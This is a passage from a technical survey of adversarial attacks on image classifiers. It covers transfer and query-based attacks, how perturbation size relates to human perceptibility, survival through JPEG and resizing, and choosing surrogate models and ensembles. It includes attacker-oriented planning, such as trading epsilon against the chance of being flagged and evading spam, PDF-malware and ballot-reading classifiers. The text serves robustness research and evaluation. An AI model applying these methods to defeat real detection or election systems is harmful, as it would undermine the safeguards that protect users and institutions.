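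Weak baselines are another problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several later gradient attacks, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, perform worse than the older VMI-FGSM. They also note that some papers on input transformations compare their method only with gradient attacks, which are usually weaker. A claim to beat earlier methods is therefore unconvincing unless the comparison includes the best attack from the same family.

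### Attacks that query the target instead

A query-based attack needs no surrogate, so it can't overfit one. The number of queries it requires depends on whether the target returns scores or only labels.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and recording how the score changes. For the earlier linear target with four pixels, this takes five queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a single gradient takes 150,529 queries. Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021) report in *EvoBA* that a later method, AutoZOOM, cut the number of queries by up to 93% by searching in a smaller version of the image space.

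EvoBA is an attack that doesn't use gradients. It randomly picks a small batch of pixels and creates several copies of the image with random values at those pixels. It submits every copy to the model, keeps the one that gives the lowest confidence in the correct class, and repeats the process from that copy. It stops when the label changes or the budget runs out. The attack needs only the top class and its confidence, because the correct class remains on top until the attack succeeds.

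EvoBA's number of queries is roughly the number of rounds times the number of copies per round. For a fixed query budget, using more copies improves the choice in each round but leaves fewer rounds. Each round changes additional pixels, so using fewer copies and more rounds makes the final perturbation larger. Ilie and colleagues found that EvoBA needed fewer queries than AutoZOOM or SimBA, an attack that changes random pixels and keeps each change that lowers the score.

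When the model returns only labels, most queries return the same label as the one before. In the four-pixel example, lowering the first pixel by 0.01 reduces the margin from 0.24 to 0.21, but the label stays the same. The attacker has to find how much each pixel must change to flip the label, which is 0.08 for the first pixel, 0.12 for the second and fourth, and 0.24 for the third. These distances are inversely proportional to the sizes of the weights (3, 2, 1 and 2), so they give the attacker the same information as the scores. Finding each distance to the nearest 1/255 by repeated halving takes seven or eight queries, plus one or two to find the right direction. The attack therefore takes about 35 queries, compared with five when the model returns scores.

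Changing one pixel of a photograph almost never flips the label, so a method that relies on such flips would fail. The attacker can instead start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original, using queries to check that it is still misclassified. This attack starts with a successful image, but the perturbation is large at first and shrinks only as the attacker makes more queries.

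## Perturbation size and its effect on success

Under the maximum norm, epsilon limits how much each colour value may change. It doesn't limit how many values change, where they are in the picture or what pattern the changes form. Two perturbations with the same epsilon can therefore differ greatly in total size, visibility and effect on the target.

### What epsilon allows under different norms

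A perturbation δ has the largest Euclidean norm that epsilon permits when every value moves by the full amount. For an image with *N* colour values,

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\sqrt N$$

For a 224-by-224 colour image, √*N* is about 388.

| Limit under the maximum norm | Largest Euclidean change | Black pixels that could turn white for the same Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 12 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 49 |
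| 16/255 | 24.3 | 197 |

Real attacks stay slightly below these figures, because a value close to black or white may not have room to move the full distance.

Under the Euclidean norm, faint noise of 8/255 over the whole picture is about as large as a white square of 7 by 7 pixels on a black background. A Euclidean limit of 12.2 allows both, but a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 allows only the noise.

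With smaller Euclidean limits, neither norm is stricter in every case. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark on ImageNet photographs, uses limits of 8/255 under the maximum norm and 5 under the Euclidean norm, and describes both as almost imperceptible. On a 224-by-224 image, a Euclidean change of 5 spread evenly moves each value by only 3.3/255, less than half of what the maximum-norm limit allows. But the Euclidean limit also allows eight black pixels to turn white, which the maximum-norm limit rules out. Success rates under the two limits are therefore not directly comparable.

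The conversion also depends on the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a limit of 8/255 on each value permits a Euclidean change of at most about 1.7. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon remove this dependence by dividing the Euclidean change by the square root of the number of values. On their scale of 0 to 255, a perturbation within 8/255 has a distortion of at most 8 on any image. However, faint noise and a small white square can have the same distortion.

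In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts looked at attacked ballot images and voted on the noise level that counted as imperceptible for each kind of attack. The levels they chose varied widely: 16/255 for the maximum norm, 2 for the Euclidean norm, 20 for the sum of all absolute changes, and 64/255 for an attack that limits both the number of altered pixels and the change to each.

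### Success as a curve

A success rate at one epsilon is a single point on the curve of success rate against perturbation size. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used the whole curve to test security. They limited the distance between the altered sample and the original to $d_{\max}$, then raised this limit to simulate increasingly pessimistic scenarios. When $d_{\max}$ is zero, the test is an ordinary evaluation on unaltered samples. One classifier is more secure than another if its errors increase more slowly as $d_{\max}$ rises.

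In a test on malicious PDF files, $d_{\max}$ was the maximum number of keywords the attacker could add, and it ranged from 0 to 50. Each detector was set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, and the test measured the share of malicious files it missed. Linear support vector machines missed nearly all malicious files after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. Support vector machines with a curved decision boundary took more added keywords to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust than either.

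The neural networks' result depended on the attack. Their output barely changed far from the decision boundary, so the gradient search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the search towards known harmless files, the attack evaded the networks more often. A flat success curve can therefore mean that the search failed, so it isn't enough to show that the model is secure.

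They also argued that the distance measure should reflect how difficult changes are for the attacker in the particular application. A spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Someone altering a malicious PDF can easily add content but may corrupt the file by removing any. For handwritten digits, they limited the total change in grey level to 5,000, or about 6 levels per pixel on average.

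In practice, an attack algorithm's success can fall as the perturbation limit rises. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a white-box attack on a VGG-16 network that reads ballots reduced the network's accuracy to zero at a limit of 64/255, but left it at 45.3% at 255/255. A limit of 255/255 permits every possible image, including those that fooled the network at 64/255, so the algorithm must have missed some that would have worked.

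The curve can also level off so early that a test at a large epsilon tells a defender nothing. In the purifier tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, where surrogate and target shared a classifier, the attack had these success rates against four of the purifiers:

| Purifier | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrastDiff | 58.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| DiffPure | 63.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 82.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
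| SSNI | 91.2% | 99.6% | 100% |

At 4/255, ContrastDiff is 33 points harder to fool than SSNI. The difference shrinks to less than 3 points at 8/255 and disappears at 16/255.

Epsilon also affects how attack algorithms compare. When attacks are transferred between different adversarially trained classifiers, PGD and OPS perform almost equally at 4/255, but at 16/255 PGD reaches an average transfer rate of 37.2% and OPS 48.5%. OPS gains more from the larger epsilon, which may help explain why it did so much better in the comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues at 16/255 than in the tests by Fenaux and colleagues at 4/255 and 8/255.

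### Direction and length

A perturbation has a direction, which determines the proportions in which the colour values change, and a length. Maho and colleagues separate the two by writing the altered image as

$$x_a=x+d\,u,\qquad \|u\|_2=\sqrt N$$

Here *u* is the direction that the attack finds on the surrogate. As in their transferability score, *d* is the smallest distortion along *u* that changes the target's output, regardless of the size of the perturbation the attack produced.

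In this procedure, epsilon affects only the search for *u*. Maho and colleagues ran three transfer attacks with several values of epsilon and plotted success against distortion. Each attack's curves were similar across these values, so allowing a larger perturbation during the search did not produce a noticeably better or worse direction.

Whether the attack works still depends on the perturbation's length, because the comparison lets each direction have whatever length it needs to reach the target's boundary. In the four-pixel example, the surrogate's signs give the same direction at every epsilon, but an epsilon of 0.02 is only half of what the attacker needs to reach that boundary.

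The length a perturbation needs to fool the target also varies widely with its direction. For a picture of a computer mouse, the best surrogate's direction fooled the target at a distortion of 5.62, while a randomly chosen surrogate's direction needed 35.9. A perturbation within 8/255 can't have a distortion above 8, so no attack within that limit can succeed along the second direction.

The finding is also empirical, so it may not hold for every attack. In the two-pixel example of the iterated attack, the second pixel's change reversed direction only because the first pixel had already changed enough to reverse the second's gradient. With a smaller epsilon, the final perturbation would have had a different direction. Maho and colleagues tested three attacks on 100 images, and only one of their 48 models was a very robust, adversarially trained network.

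*Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (2021) reports that, among attacks with the same maximum-norm limit, those whose perturbations have larger Euclidean norms transfer better, and that increasing this norm for a given attack improves its transfer. This supports the suspicion that the single-step attack FGSM succeeds partly because it moves every value by the full epsilon.

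The paper further claims that almost all attacks transfer equally well once the Euclidean norm is also fixed. The results of Maho and colleagues do not support this as a general rule. Their transferability score compares attacks by Euclidean distortion alone, and with the best surrogate, DIM scores 0.52 and I-FGSM only 0.29. The length of the perturbation therefore explains part of the difference between algorithms, and its direction explains the rest.

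### Choosing a length for a given chance of success

An attacker with a single attempt has to estimate in advance how long the perturbation must be. *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression* (Gubri, 2018) derives this length for logistic regression, a simple model that, like the four-pixel model, chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted total.

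The attacker knows how the defender trains the model but doesn't have the defender's data, so the attacker trains a surrogate on similar data to get an estimate $\hat\beta$ of the target's weights. Standard statistical theory also gives a covariance matrix *V*, which describes how much the weights would vary if the model were retrained on a new sample. The attacker computes the smallest perturbation δ that brings the image to the surrogate's decision boundary, then multiplies it by an intensity λ.

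Let $\tilde x$ be the image with a 1 added in front for the constant, and $\tilde\delta$ the perturbation with a 0 in front. For an image with a positive total, the attack succeeds if the target's total falls to zero or below. With large training samples the target's unknown total is approximately normally distributed, so the chance of success is α when

$$(\tilde x+\lambda\tilde\delta)^\top\hat\beta+z_\alpha\sqrt{(\tilde x+\lambda\tilde\delta)^\top V(\tilde x+\lambda\tilde\delta)}=0$$

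The first term is the expected total and the square root is its standard deviation. The number $z_\alpha$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α, for example 1.28 for 90% and 1.64 for 95%. Moving the first term to the other side and squaring gives a quadratic equation for λ:

$$\lambda^2\,\tilde\delta^\top A\tilde\delta+2\lambda\,\tilde x^\top A\tilde\delta+\tilde x^\top A\tilde x=0,\qquad A=\hat\beta\hat\beta^\top-z_\alpha^2V$$

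Squaring can introduce a false solution, so the attacker keeps the solution that satisfies the original equation. If the target already misclassifies the unaltered image with a probability above α, the intensity is zero.

For α = 50%, $z_\alpha$ is zero and λ is 1, so an image that stops exactly at the surrogate's boundary has a 50% chance of fooling the target. Suppose the surrogate's total for the original image is 2 and the target's total has a standard deviation of 0.5 at every intensity. The attacker then needs an intensity of 1.32 for a 90% chance of success and 1.58 for 99%. If the standard deviation were 1, the attacker would need an intensity of 1.64 for a 90% chance.

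The uncertainty grows with the intensity λ, so some success rates may be impossible to achieve. If the estimated effect of the perturbation on the target's total is only twice its standard error, the chance of success approaches about 98% as λ grows, rather than 100%.

Gubri applied the method to spam and found that its results depend heavily on details of the training. Three versions of the spam filter, trained with different software or regularisation, had accuracies between 92.6% and 92.8%, but the intensities for a 95% chance of success on one message were 12.06, 1.33 and 1.28. Most of the difference came from a single weight, which was about −48 in the first version and −3 in the second. An attacker who guesses the training procedure wrongly can therefore choose an intensity nine times too large or too small.

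The necessary intensity also varied widely between samples, so multiplying every perturbation by the same number is inefficient. It makes some larger than necessary and leaves others too small.

The image experiment is less informative because its model, which classified pictures of cats and dogs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, was only 58% accurate on new pictures. In both experiments, Gubri reports the calculated intensities but doesn't measure success against separately trained targets, so neither tests whether an attack planned to succeed 90% of the time does so. The method is also hard to scale up, because computing *V* requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every input. Deep networks have no comparable formula for the distribution of the trained weights, so an attacker would have to estimate the length from experiments on other models.

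### Whether epsilon is a free choice

It is possible to argue that a real attacker would have no reason to respect the epsilon that a benchmark sets:

1. Epsilon is a setting in the attacker's own software, and no image format enforces it.
2. A larger epsilon permits every perturbation that a smaller one permits, so it can't reduce the best possible success.
3. A larger perturbation costs the attacker nothing.
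4. The attacker should therefore choose the largest possible epsilon, and tests at 4/255 or 8/255 describe someone who holds back for no reason.

The first premise is true for an attacker who edits a digital file, but less accurate for one who has to print a sticker or mark a ballot, because the printer, the camera and the available surface limit what reaches the model. The second premise is correct about what is possible, but the ballot experiment shows that an actual algorithm can do worse when allowed a larger perturbation.

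The third premise is usually the weak one. A person or an automated detector may reject the image. The image may also have to remain useful. For example, a seller who alters a product photograph to get it past a filter still wants customers to recognise the product. In these cases epsilon represents a real limit, but does so poorly if people or detectors react more to the perturbation's pattern than to its largest change.

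Some attackers don't need their changes to be invisible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) examines the situations that researchers cite to justify small perturbations, and whether a motivated attacker would use such perturbations at all when other methods might serve the same goal. According to the paper, papers on defences only occasionally mention real-world examples and almost never discuss them at length. If nobody inspects an upload and its viewers tolerate some noise, the attacker can use a perturbation far larger than 16/255. They can also crop the picture or add a border, which a limit on each colour value doesn't describe.

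Epsilon is a reasonable constraint in a test if the tester can say what it represents. If it represents an attacker's need to avoid notice, the tester needs evidence about which changes to an image people can see.

### What people notice

Experiments consistently show that people notice larger perturbations more often, but the threshold varies between experiments. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared attacked pictures with the originals and rated the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The average rating was below 2 for perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255, and above 2.5 for 16 and 32.

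*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested noise meant to protect photographs of faces. Volunteers saw an original and an altered photograph and had to identify the altered one. At 4/255 they did no better than chance (50%), and at 8/255 they were right 60.8% of the time.

Perturbations are harder to spot for people who see only one picture. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged 50 images, half of them altered. They flagged 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They knew to look for perturbations, so an ordinary user would probably flag fewer.

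*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. Its human trials also found poor detection at small epsilons, but detection improved so much as epsilon grew that the paper considers 8/255 possibly too noticeable for a truly successful attack. It also says that even untrained operators could usually identify the cause of a model's error at that level. This result is hard to reconcile with the face study unless the images, the attacks or the viewing conditions matter a great deal.

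Perturbations with the same epsilon can differ greatly in visibility, depending on the attack. In a second test in the 2026 study, each participant saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA and about 30% of those from each of two versions of M-Attack. These figures are relative, because all 40 pictures were altered and the instructions forced an average of 50%.

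An older comparison found an even larger difference. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) displayed the same perturbations at increasing strength. It reported that the perturbation from a sign-based attack became visible when its largest change was about 15 steps out of 255, while one from an attack called BFGS became visible only at about 100. The sign-based attack spreads its change evenly over the picture, whereas BFGS reaches its maximum in only a few places.

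*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that the norm value at which people begin to notice a change to a picture depends on the kind of change. If people judged pictures by a particular norm, that value would be the same for every kind. Participants noticed a PGD perturbation at a median Euclidean norm of 1,049 (on the 0 to 255 scale), but a coloured box only at 4,402. Under the maximum norm, the median was 35 for one box and 12 for a larger one.

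*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight shift or rotation of an image is nearly invisible but can be very large under these norms. For example, if an image consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel changes every value from one extreme to the other. The Euclidean change is 388 on a 224-by-224 colour image, the largest possible, yet the picture looks the same.

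In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) also found that norms do not correlate with human judgement. They collected people's ratings of attacked images and used them to evaluate fifteen other measures of image similarity.

Two common alternatives are SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures, and LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts and equals 0 for identical pictures. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both:

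| Epsilon | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured an LPIPS of 0.067 for its attack at 8/255. Saving the same pictures as high-quality JPEG files gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. By this measure, the attack changed the pictures about as much as the crop and resize did, although it was visible in some of them on close inspection. Neither paper calls its perturbations imperceptible, and the *RAID* paper explains that a low score shows only that the measured distance is small.

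A perturbation with the same epsilon can be invisible on one picture and obvious on another, so an attacker or tester could set a separate limit for each picture. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* attributes this suggestion to Sharif and colleagues. Separate limits would reflect the attacker's need to go unnoticed better than a common epsilon, but the attacker or tester would have to measure visibility for every picture.

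A perturbation can also affect a person who doesn't notice it. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes designed to mislead neural networks also influence people's perception.

### Testing at 4/255 or 16/255

Many studies of transfer use untargeted attacks at 16/255, which *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) describes as the standard protocol. Wang, Zheng and colleagues think this can overstate transfer, because a perturbation that large may damage the picture's content and cause errors in many models, even if they share no particular weakness. They prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the main test and targeted attacks at 16/255 as a second one, since general damage is unlikely to produce one chosen label.

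The same seven attacks were run under each protocol. The surrogate was an undefended ResNet-50, and the figures are average success rates on three other undefended networks.

| Attack | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.8% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 5.7% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| P2FA | 5.5% | 30.2% | 0.7% |
| BFA | 6.9% | 51.4% | 0.6% |
| MEF | 8.6% | 49.4% | 1.6% |
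| AWT | 8.1% | 50.2% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 14.3% | 71.9% | 11.7% |

The differences between the columns are large, but they don't establish that general damage is the cause. PGD has the same limit of 16/255 as the other attacks and fools the three networks only 6.2% of the time, so being allowed to change the picture that much is not enough for a high success rate. The more successful attacks may do more damage because of the pattern of their changes, or they may change the picture in directions to which several networks are sensitive.

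Using an adversarially trained Swin-B as the surrogate raises PGD's success rate from 6.2% to 78.5%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the protocol is too permissive, but the algorithm and epsilon had not changed, so the increase came from the surrogate. Robust surrogates could give better directions for the perturbation, or their perturbations could alter the parts of an object that every model uses to recognize it.

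To help separate these explanations, researchers could run a control in which they add random noise to each picture, with the same Euclidean norm as the attack's perturbation, or add the perturbation computed for one picture to another. Errors that still occur would reflect general damage, while errors that occur only under the original attack would depend on its having found a suitable direction for that picture. The comparison of protocols includes no such control.

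The low transfer rates of targeted AWT and BFA attacks partly reflect failed optimisation, since AWT produced the chosen label on its own surrogate only 13.6% of the time and BFA only 27.0%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list ten steps for both targeted and untargeted attacks, whereas Wang, Ge and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted ones. The targeted transfer rates for PGD and OPS are more informative, because both attacks succeeded on the surrogate at least 99% of the time.

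Which epsilon is better depends on the purpose of the test. The smaller one is better for finding out whether models share a weakness, because success is less likely to be due to damage to the picture. To estimate risk, the tester should use the largest perturbation the attacker could get away with, because an error caused by general damage counts as much as any other.

A rough calculation shows how large that may be. Suppose an OPS attack has to fool the target without anyone flagging the picture, and inspectors flag 42% of pictures at 16/255 and none at 4/255. The chance of success is then 0.719 × 0.58, or 42%, at the larger epsilon, against 14% at the smaller one. The larger perturbation remains better as long as at least a fifth of the pictures pass unnoticed. (The 42% comes from a different attack and other pictures, so this is only an illustration.)

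At 16/255 the attacker's success rate is 27 percentage points higher than with the smaller perturbation, but the attacker has a 42% chance of being flagged. The smaller perturbation is the better choice if being flagged harms the attacker more than about two thirds as much as a success helps.

### Rounding, resizing and compression

An altered image may also change between the attacker's computer and the target network. Saving the image rounds its pixel values to whole steps of 1/255, which removes any change smaller than half a step. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* left perturbations below one step out of its user study because a display would round them away.

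Rounding moves each value by at most half a step, which usually matters little at 4/255 or 8/255 but much more for minimum-norm attacks. If the white-box attack on CoaT-Lite reached its distortion of 0.19 by changing every value by 0.19 steps, rounding would restore the original picture. To produce that distortion in an ordinary image file, the attack would have to change about 3.6% of the values by one whole step and leave the rest unchanged.

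Resizing weakens fine-grained perturbations more than smooth ones because it mixes neighbouring pixels. For example, a picture's width and height can be halved by averaging each block of four pixels. If the perturbation raises all four pixels by 8/255, the average also rises by 8/255, but if it raises two and lowers two by that amount, the changes cancel. When the signs are independent and random, the perturbation's root-mean-square size falls by half.

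JPEG compression can erase a perturbation or enlarge it. It describes each small block of the picture as a sum of patterns, from smooth to finely detailed, and rounds the strength of each pattern, typically rounding the fine ones more coarsely. Suppose it rounds the strength of one pattern to the nearest multiple of 20, so that 43 becomes 40. If a perturbation raises the strength by 4, to 47, it still becomes 40 and the change vanishes. If the perturbation raises it by 8, to 51, it becomes 60, and the change grows from 8 to 20.

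In experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, ordinary PGD attacks at 4/255 fooled the unprotected classifier every time. Strong JPEG compression reduced the error rate to 19.4%, and smoothing by averaging over 5-by-5 blocks of pixels reduced it to 31.4%. The system also misclassified 10.6% of unattacked pictures after compression and 13.0% after averaging, so the attack added only 8.8 and 18.4 percentage points, respectively.

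An attacker who expects such processing can compute a perturbation that survives it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed an attack through a diffusion purifier. Still at 4/255, it succeeded 82.2% of the time after compression and 94.2% after averaging, although they had not designed it for either. A transfer attacker who lacks the target's classifier has to allow for both the processing and the difference between the models. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* reproduces part of this situation by giving each target its official preprocessing, which the attacker doesn't know.

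## Selecting a surrogate and an algorithm with few queries

Anyone can download pre-trained image classifiers, so an attacker usually has many possible surrogates and little basis for choosing among them. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* measures how much a careful choice gains over a random one, and how much of that gain an attacker can get with only a few queries to the target. The results are from 2023 and are based on models of that time.

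### What a careful choice is worth

Maho and colleagues used each of 48 ImageNet classifiers as both a surrogate and a target. They tested on 100 photographs that all 48 models classified correctly, using the transfer algorithms DIM, TAIG and DWP. TAIG averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the picture, and DWP varies the surrogate by removing some of its weights.

The comparison of ways to choose a surrogate excluded any model with an architecture similar to the target's, which left about 45 candidates for each target. This is a fair test when the target's architecture is secret, but it understates what an attacker could do against a system built on a public model. Within the MobileNetV2 and RexNet families, for example, scores came close to 0.7.

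The table gives transferability scores, where 1 matches the white-box attack and 0 the query-based one.

| How the attacker picks the surrogate | DIM | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| By similarity to the target | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| By results on the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| By both (FiT) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| With perfect knowledge | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

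If the white-box attack needs an average distortion of 1 and the query-based attack 9, these scores mean that DIM needs 10.3 with a random surrogate, which is worse than using no surrogate. It needs 7.6 with the surrogate most similar to the target, 5.8 with FiT's choice and 4.8 with the best possible choice.

Selecting by attack success rate scored −0.21 with DIM, slightly below a random pick. This fits Maho and colleagues' argument that success rates depend more on the size of a perturbation than on the quality of its direction.

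### The FiT rule

FiT gives each surrogate *S* a score for a particular target *T* and picture *x*:

$$\text{FiT}(S,T,x)=\text{ModSim}(S,T)\times\text{TransQ}(S,x)$$

ModSim measures how similar the surrogate is to the target. The attacker sends the target 200 ordinary photographs and compares its labels with the surrogate's labels for the same photographs. The comparison uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one model's label reduces uncertainty about the other's. The method comes from research on detecting stolen copies of models. More photographs improve the estimate, but the benefit levels off at about 200.

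TransQ needs no queries to the target. The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate and measures how much distortion in that direction is needed to fool each of the other candidate models. The simpler version of TransQ is one divided by the average of these distortions, so a direction that fools many models with little distortion scores high.

Suppose an attacker has three surrogates and two pictures:

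| Surrogate | ModSim | Average distortion, picture 1 | FiT, picture 1 | Average distortion, picture 2 | FiT, picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.050 | 6 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 | 0.080 | 12 | 0.033 |
| C | 0.3 | 20 | 0.015 | 5 | 0.060 |

FiT selects B for the first picture and A for the second. Similarity alone would select A for both, and TransQ alone would select B for the first and C for the second.

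Similarity falls short partly because it selects the same surrogate for every picture. In the experiment, the best overall surrogate for a target was typically the best on only about 60% of the pictures. Similarity is also symmetric, whereas transfer is often much stronger in one direction. Some models, such as a small transformer called PiT, were good surrogates for nearly every target, and DPN68b was a bad one for all of them. A measure of similarity to one target can miss these general differences in quality, but TransQ detects them.

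The 200 queries add little. With DIM, they raise the score from 0.38 for TransQ alone to 0.40. On 100 pictures with no error bars, a difference of 0.02 would not be evidence of a gain by itself, but FiT is also slightly ahead with the other two algorithms, so the gain is probably real. An attacker who can't query the target before the attack loses little by using TransQ alone.

That attacker still has to guess how long to make the perturbation, because the scores depend on using a few more queries for each picture to find the right length. TransQ also requires a lot of computation. With 45 candidates, it takes 45 attacks and about 2,000 distance measurements per picture, all on the attacker's own hardware.

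It also relies on the target behaving like the attacker's other models. The one adversarially trained model among the 48 was a very difficult target, so a direction's success on dozens of undefended networks may be weak evidence that it will work on a defended one.

An attacker could instead rank surrogates by their own properties. In the test by Fenaux and colleagues, robustness did not help identify good surrogates, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose avoiding surrogates that are sensitive to too many pixels. This rule favours robust surrogates, so it probably suits defended targets better than undefended ones at a small epsilon.

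### Choosing the algorithm as well

Maho and colleagues also used FiT to choose both a surrogate and one of seven algorithms for each picture. Four of the algorithms were ordinary white-box attacks such as PGD and I-FGSM, which the attacker runs on the surrogate. FiT's score rose from 0.40 with DIM alone to 0.48, while the best possible score rose from 0.52 to 0.65.

The increase in FiT's score is more informative than the increase in the best possible score. The best possible score assumes perfect knowledge, so extra options cannot lower it, and it would have risen even if the new algorithms had been useful on only a few pictures. FiT's score could have fallen, because FiT can choose wrongly and more options give it more chances to do so.

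The ordinary attacks help because they sometimes beat DIM on pictures that need little distortion. On their own they do poorly, with PGD scoring −0.01 and I-FGSM −0.03 even when FiT selects the surrogate. Replacing I-FGSM with DIM raises the score by 0.43 when FiT selects the surrogate. Replacing a random surrogate with FiT's choice raises it by 0.56 when DIM is the algorithm, so the two choices mattered to a similar degree in this experiment.

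### Several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack computes one perturbation on several surrogates, usually by averaging their logits or their losses. The four-pixel example shows why this can work. The target's weights are (3, −2, 1, 2). The imperfect surrogate's weights are (2, −1, −1, 1), and a perturbation based on their signs removes 6 units of the target's margin per unit of epsilon. A perturbation based on a much worse surrogate, with weights (−1, −2, 2, 1), removes only 2 units. The average of the two surrogates' weights is (0.5, −1.5, 0.5, 1), and its signs match the target's on every pixel, so the ensemble attack removes all 8 units.

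The ensemble beats both of its members because their errors differ. A second surrogate with weights (2, −1, −1.2, 1) would have been better on its own but useless in the ensemble, since it gets the same pixel wrong as the first. Averaging can also destroy information, since a surrogate with weights (−2, 1, 1, −1) would cancel the first one exactly and leave the attacker with no direction.

Maho and colleagues tested ensembles of three surrogates:

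| How the attacker picks three surrogates | DIM | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| By similarity to the target | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| FiT | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| With perfect knowledge | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

With DIM, three random surrogates (0.43) do slightly better than the single surrogate that FiT selects (0.40). They also need no preliminary queries and far less computation, so for many attackers, adding two more surrogates is a better first step than searching for the best one. With DWP, however, FiT's single choice (0.12) does better than three random surrogates (0.02).

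Maho and colleagues also attacked one target, a small transformer called xCiT-nano, with random ensembles of up to 20 models. Adding models beyond about five brought negligible improvement. All 20 scored 0.47, while the three that FiT picked from the same 20 scored 0.56. They conclude that the quality of the surrogates matters more than their number, but one target is limited evidence for that.

### Whether more surrogates keep helping

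Later studies found larger gains from large ensembles. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 20 convolutional networks as surrogates and eight other models as targets: two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and four defended models. Epsilon was 16/255, and the test set was 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly. The table gives average success rates for three of the eight algorithms tested.

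| Algorithm | Four fixed surrogates | Four redrawn at every step | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| DIM | 86.5% | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| PGN | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% |

The middle column shows the paper's own method, which draws four of the twenty surrogates at random for each step of the attack. Each surrogate has an 80% chance of being left out of any given step, and so an 11% chance of being left out of all ten. On average the attack uses about 18 of the 20 models, but it computes only as many gradients as an attack on four, a fifth of the number needed for all twenty. For MI-FGSM, it achieves about three quarters of the gain from using all twenty.

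The table also shows that a better algorithm can make up for a smaller ensemble. PGN with four surrogates does about as well as MI-FGSM with twenty. This doesn't save computation, though, because PGN samples 20 points near the image at every step.

A larger ensemble helped most on the targets that differed most from the surrogates. Going from four to twenty surrogates raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 89.7% to 99.3% on Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and from 54.7% to 85.5% on ViT-B, a transformer.

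Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates. They used targeted attacks at 8/255 on 100 images, with seven target classifiers. Success followed a simple pattern:

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log(\text{number of surrogates})+C$$

Under this formula, each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 10 points, going from one surrogate to four adds 20 points with three extra models, and adding another 20 points requires twelve more. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu, Chen and colleagues had to reduce epsilon to 2/255 to observe the pattern, because success would otherwise have reached that limit too quickly.

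They also argue theoretically that if an attacker could sample surrogates independently from the population of all classifiers, the ensemble's average loss over that population would approach the best achievable value as the ensemble grew. The gap would be inversely proportional to the number of surrogates. They acknowledge that public models don't meet this condition. Many share training data, and the attacker doesn't pick them independently.

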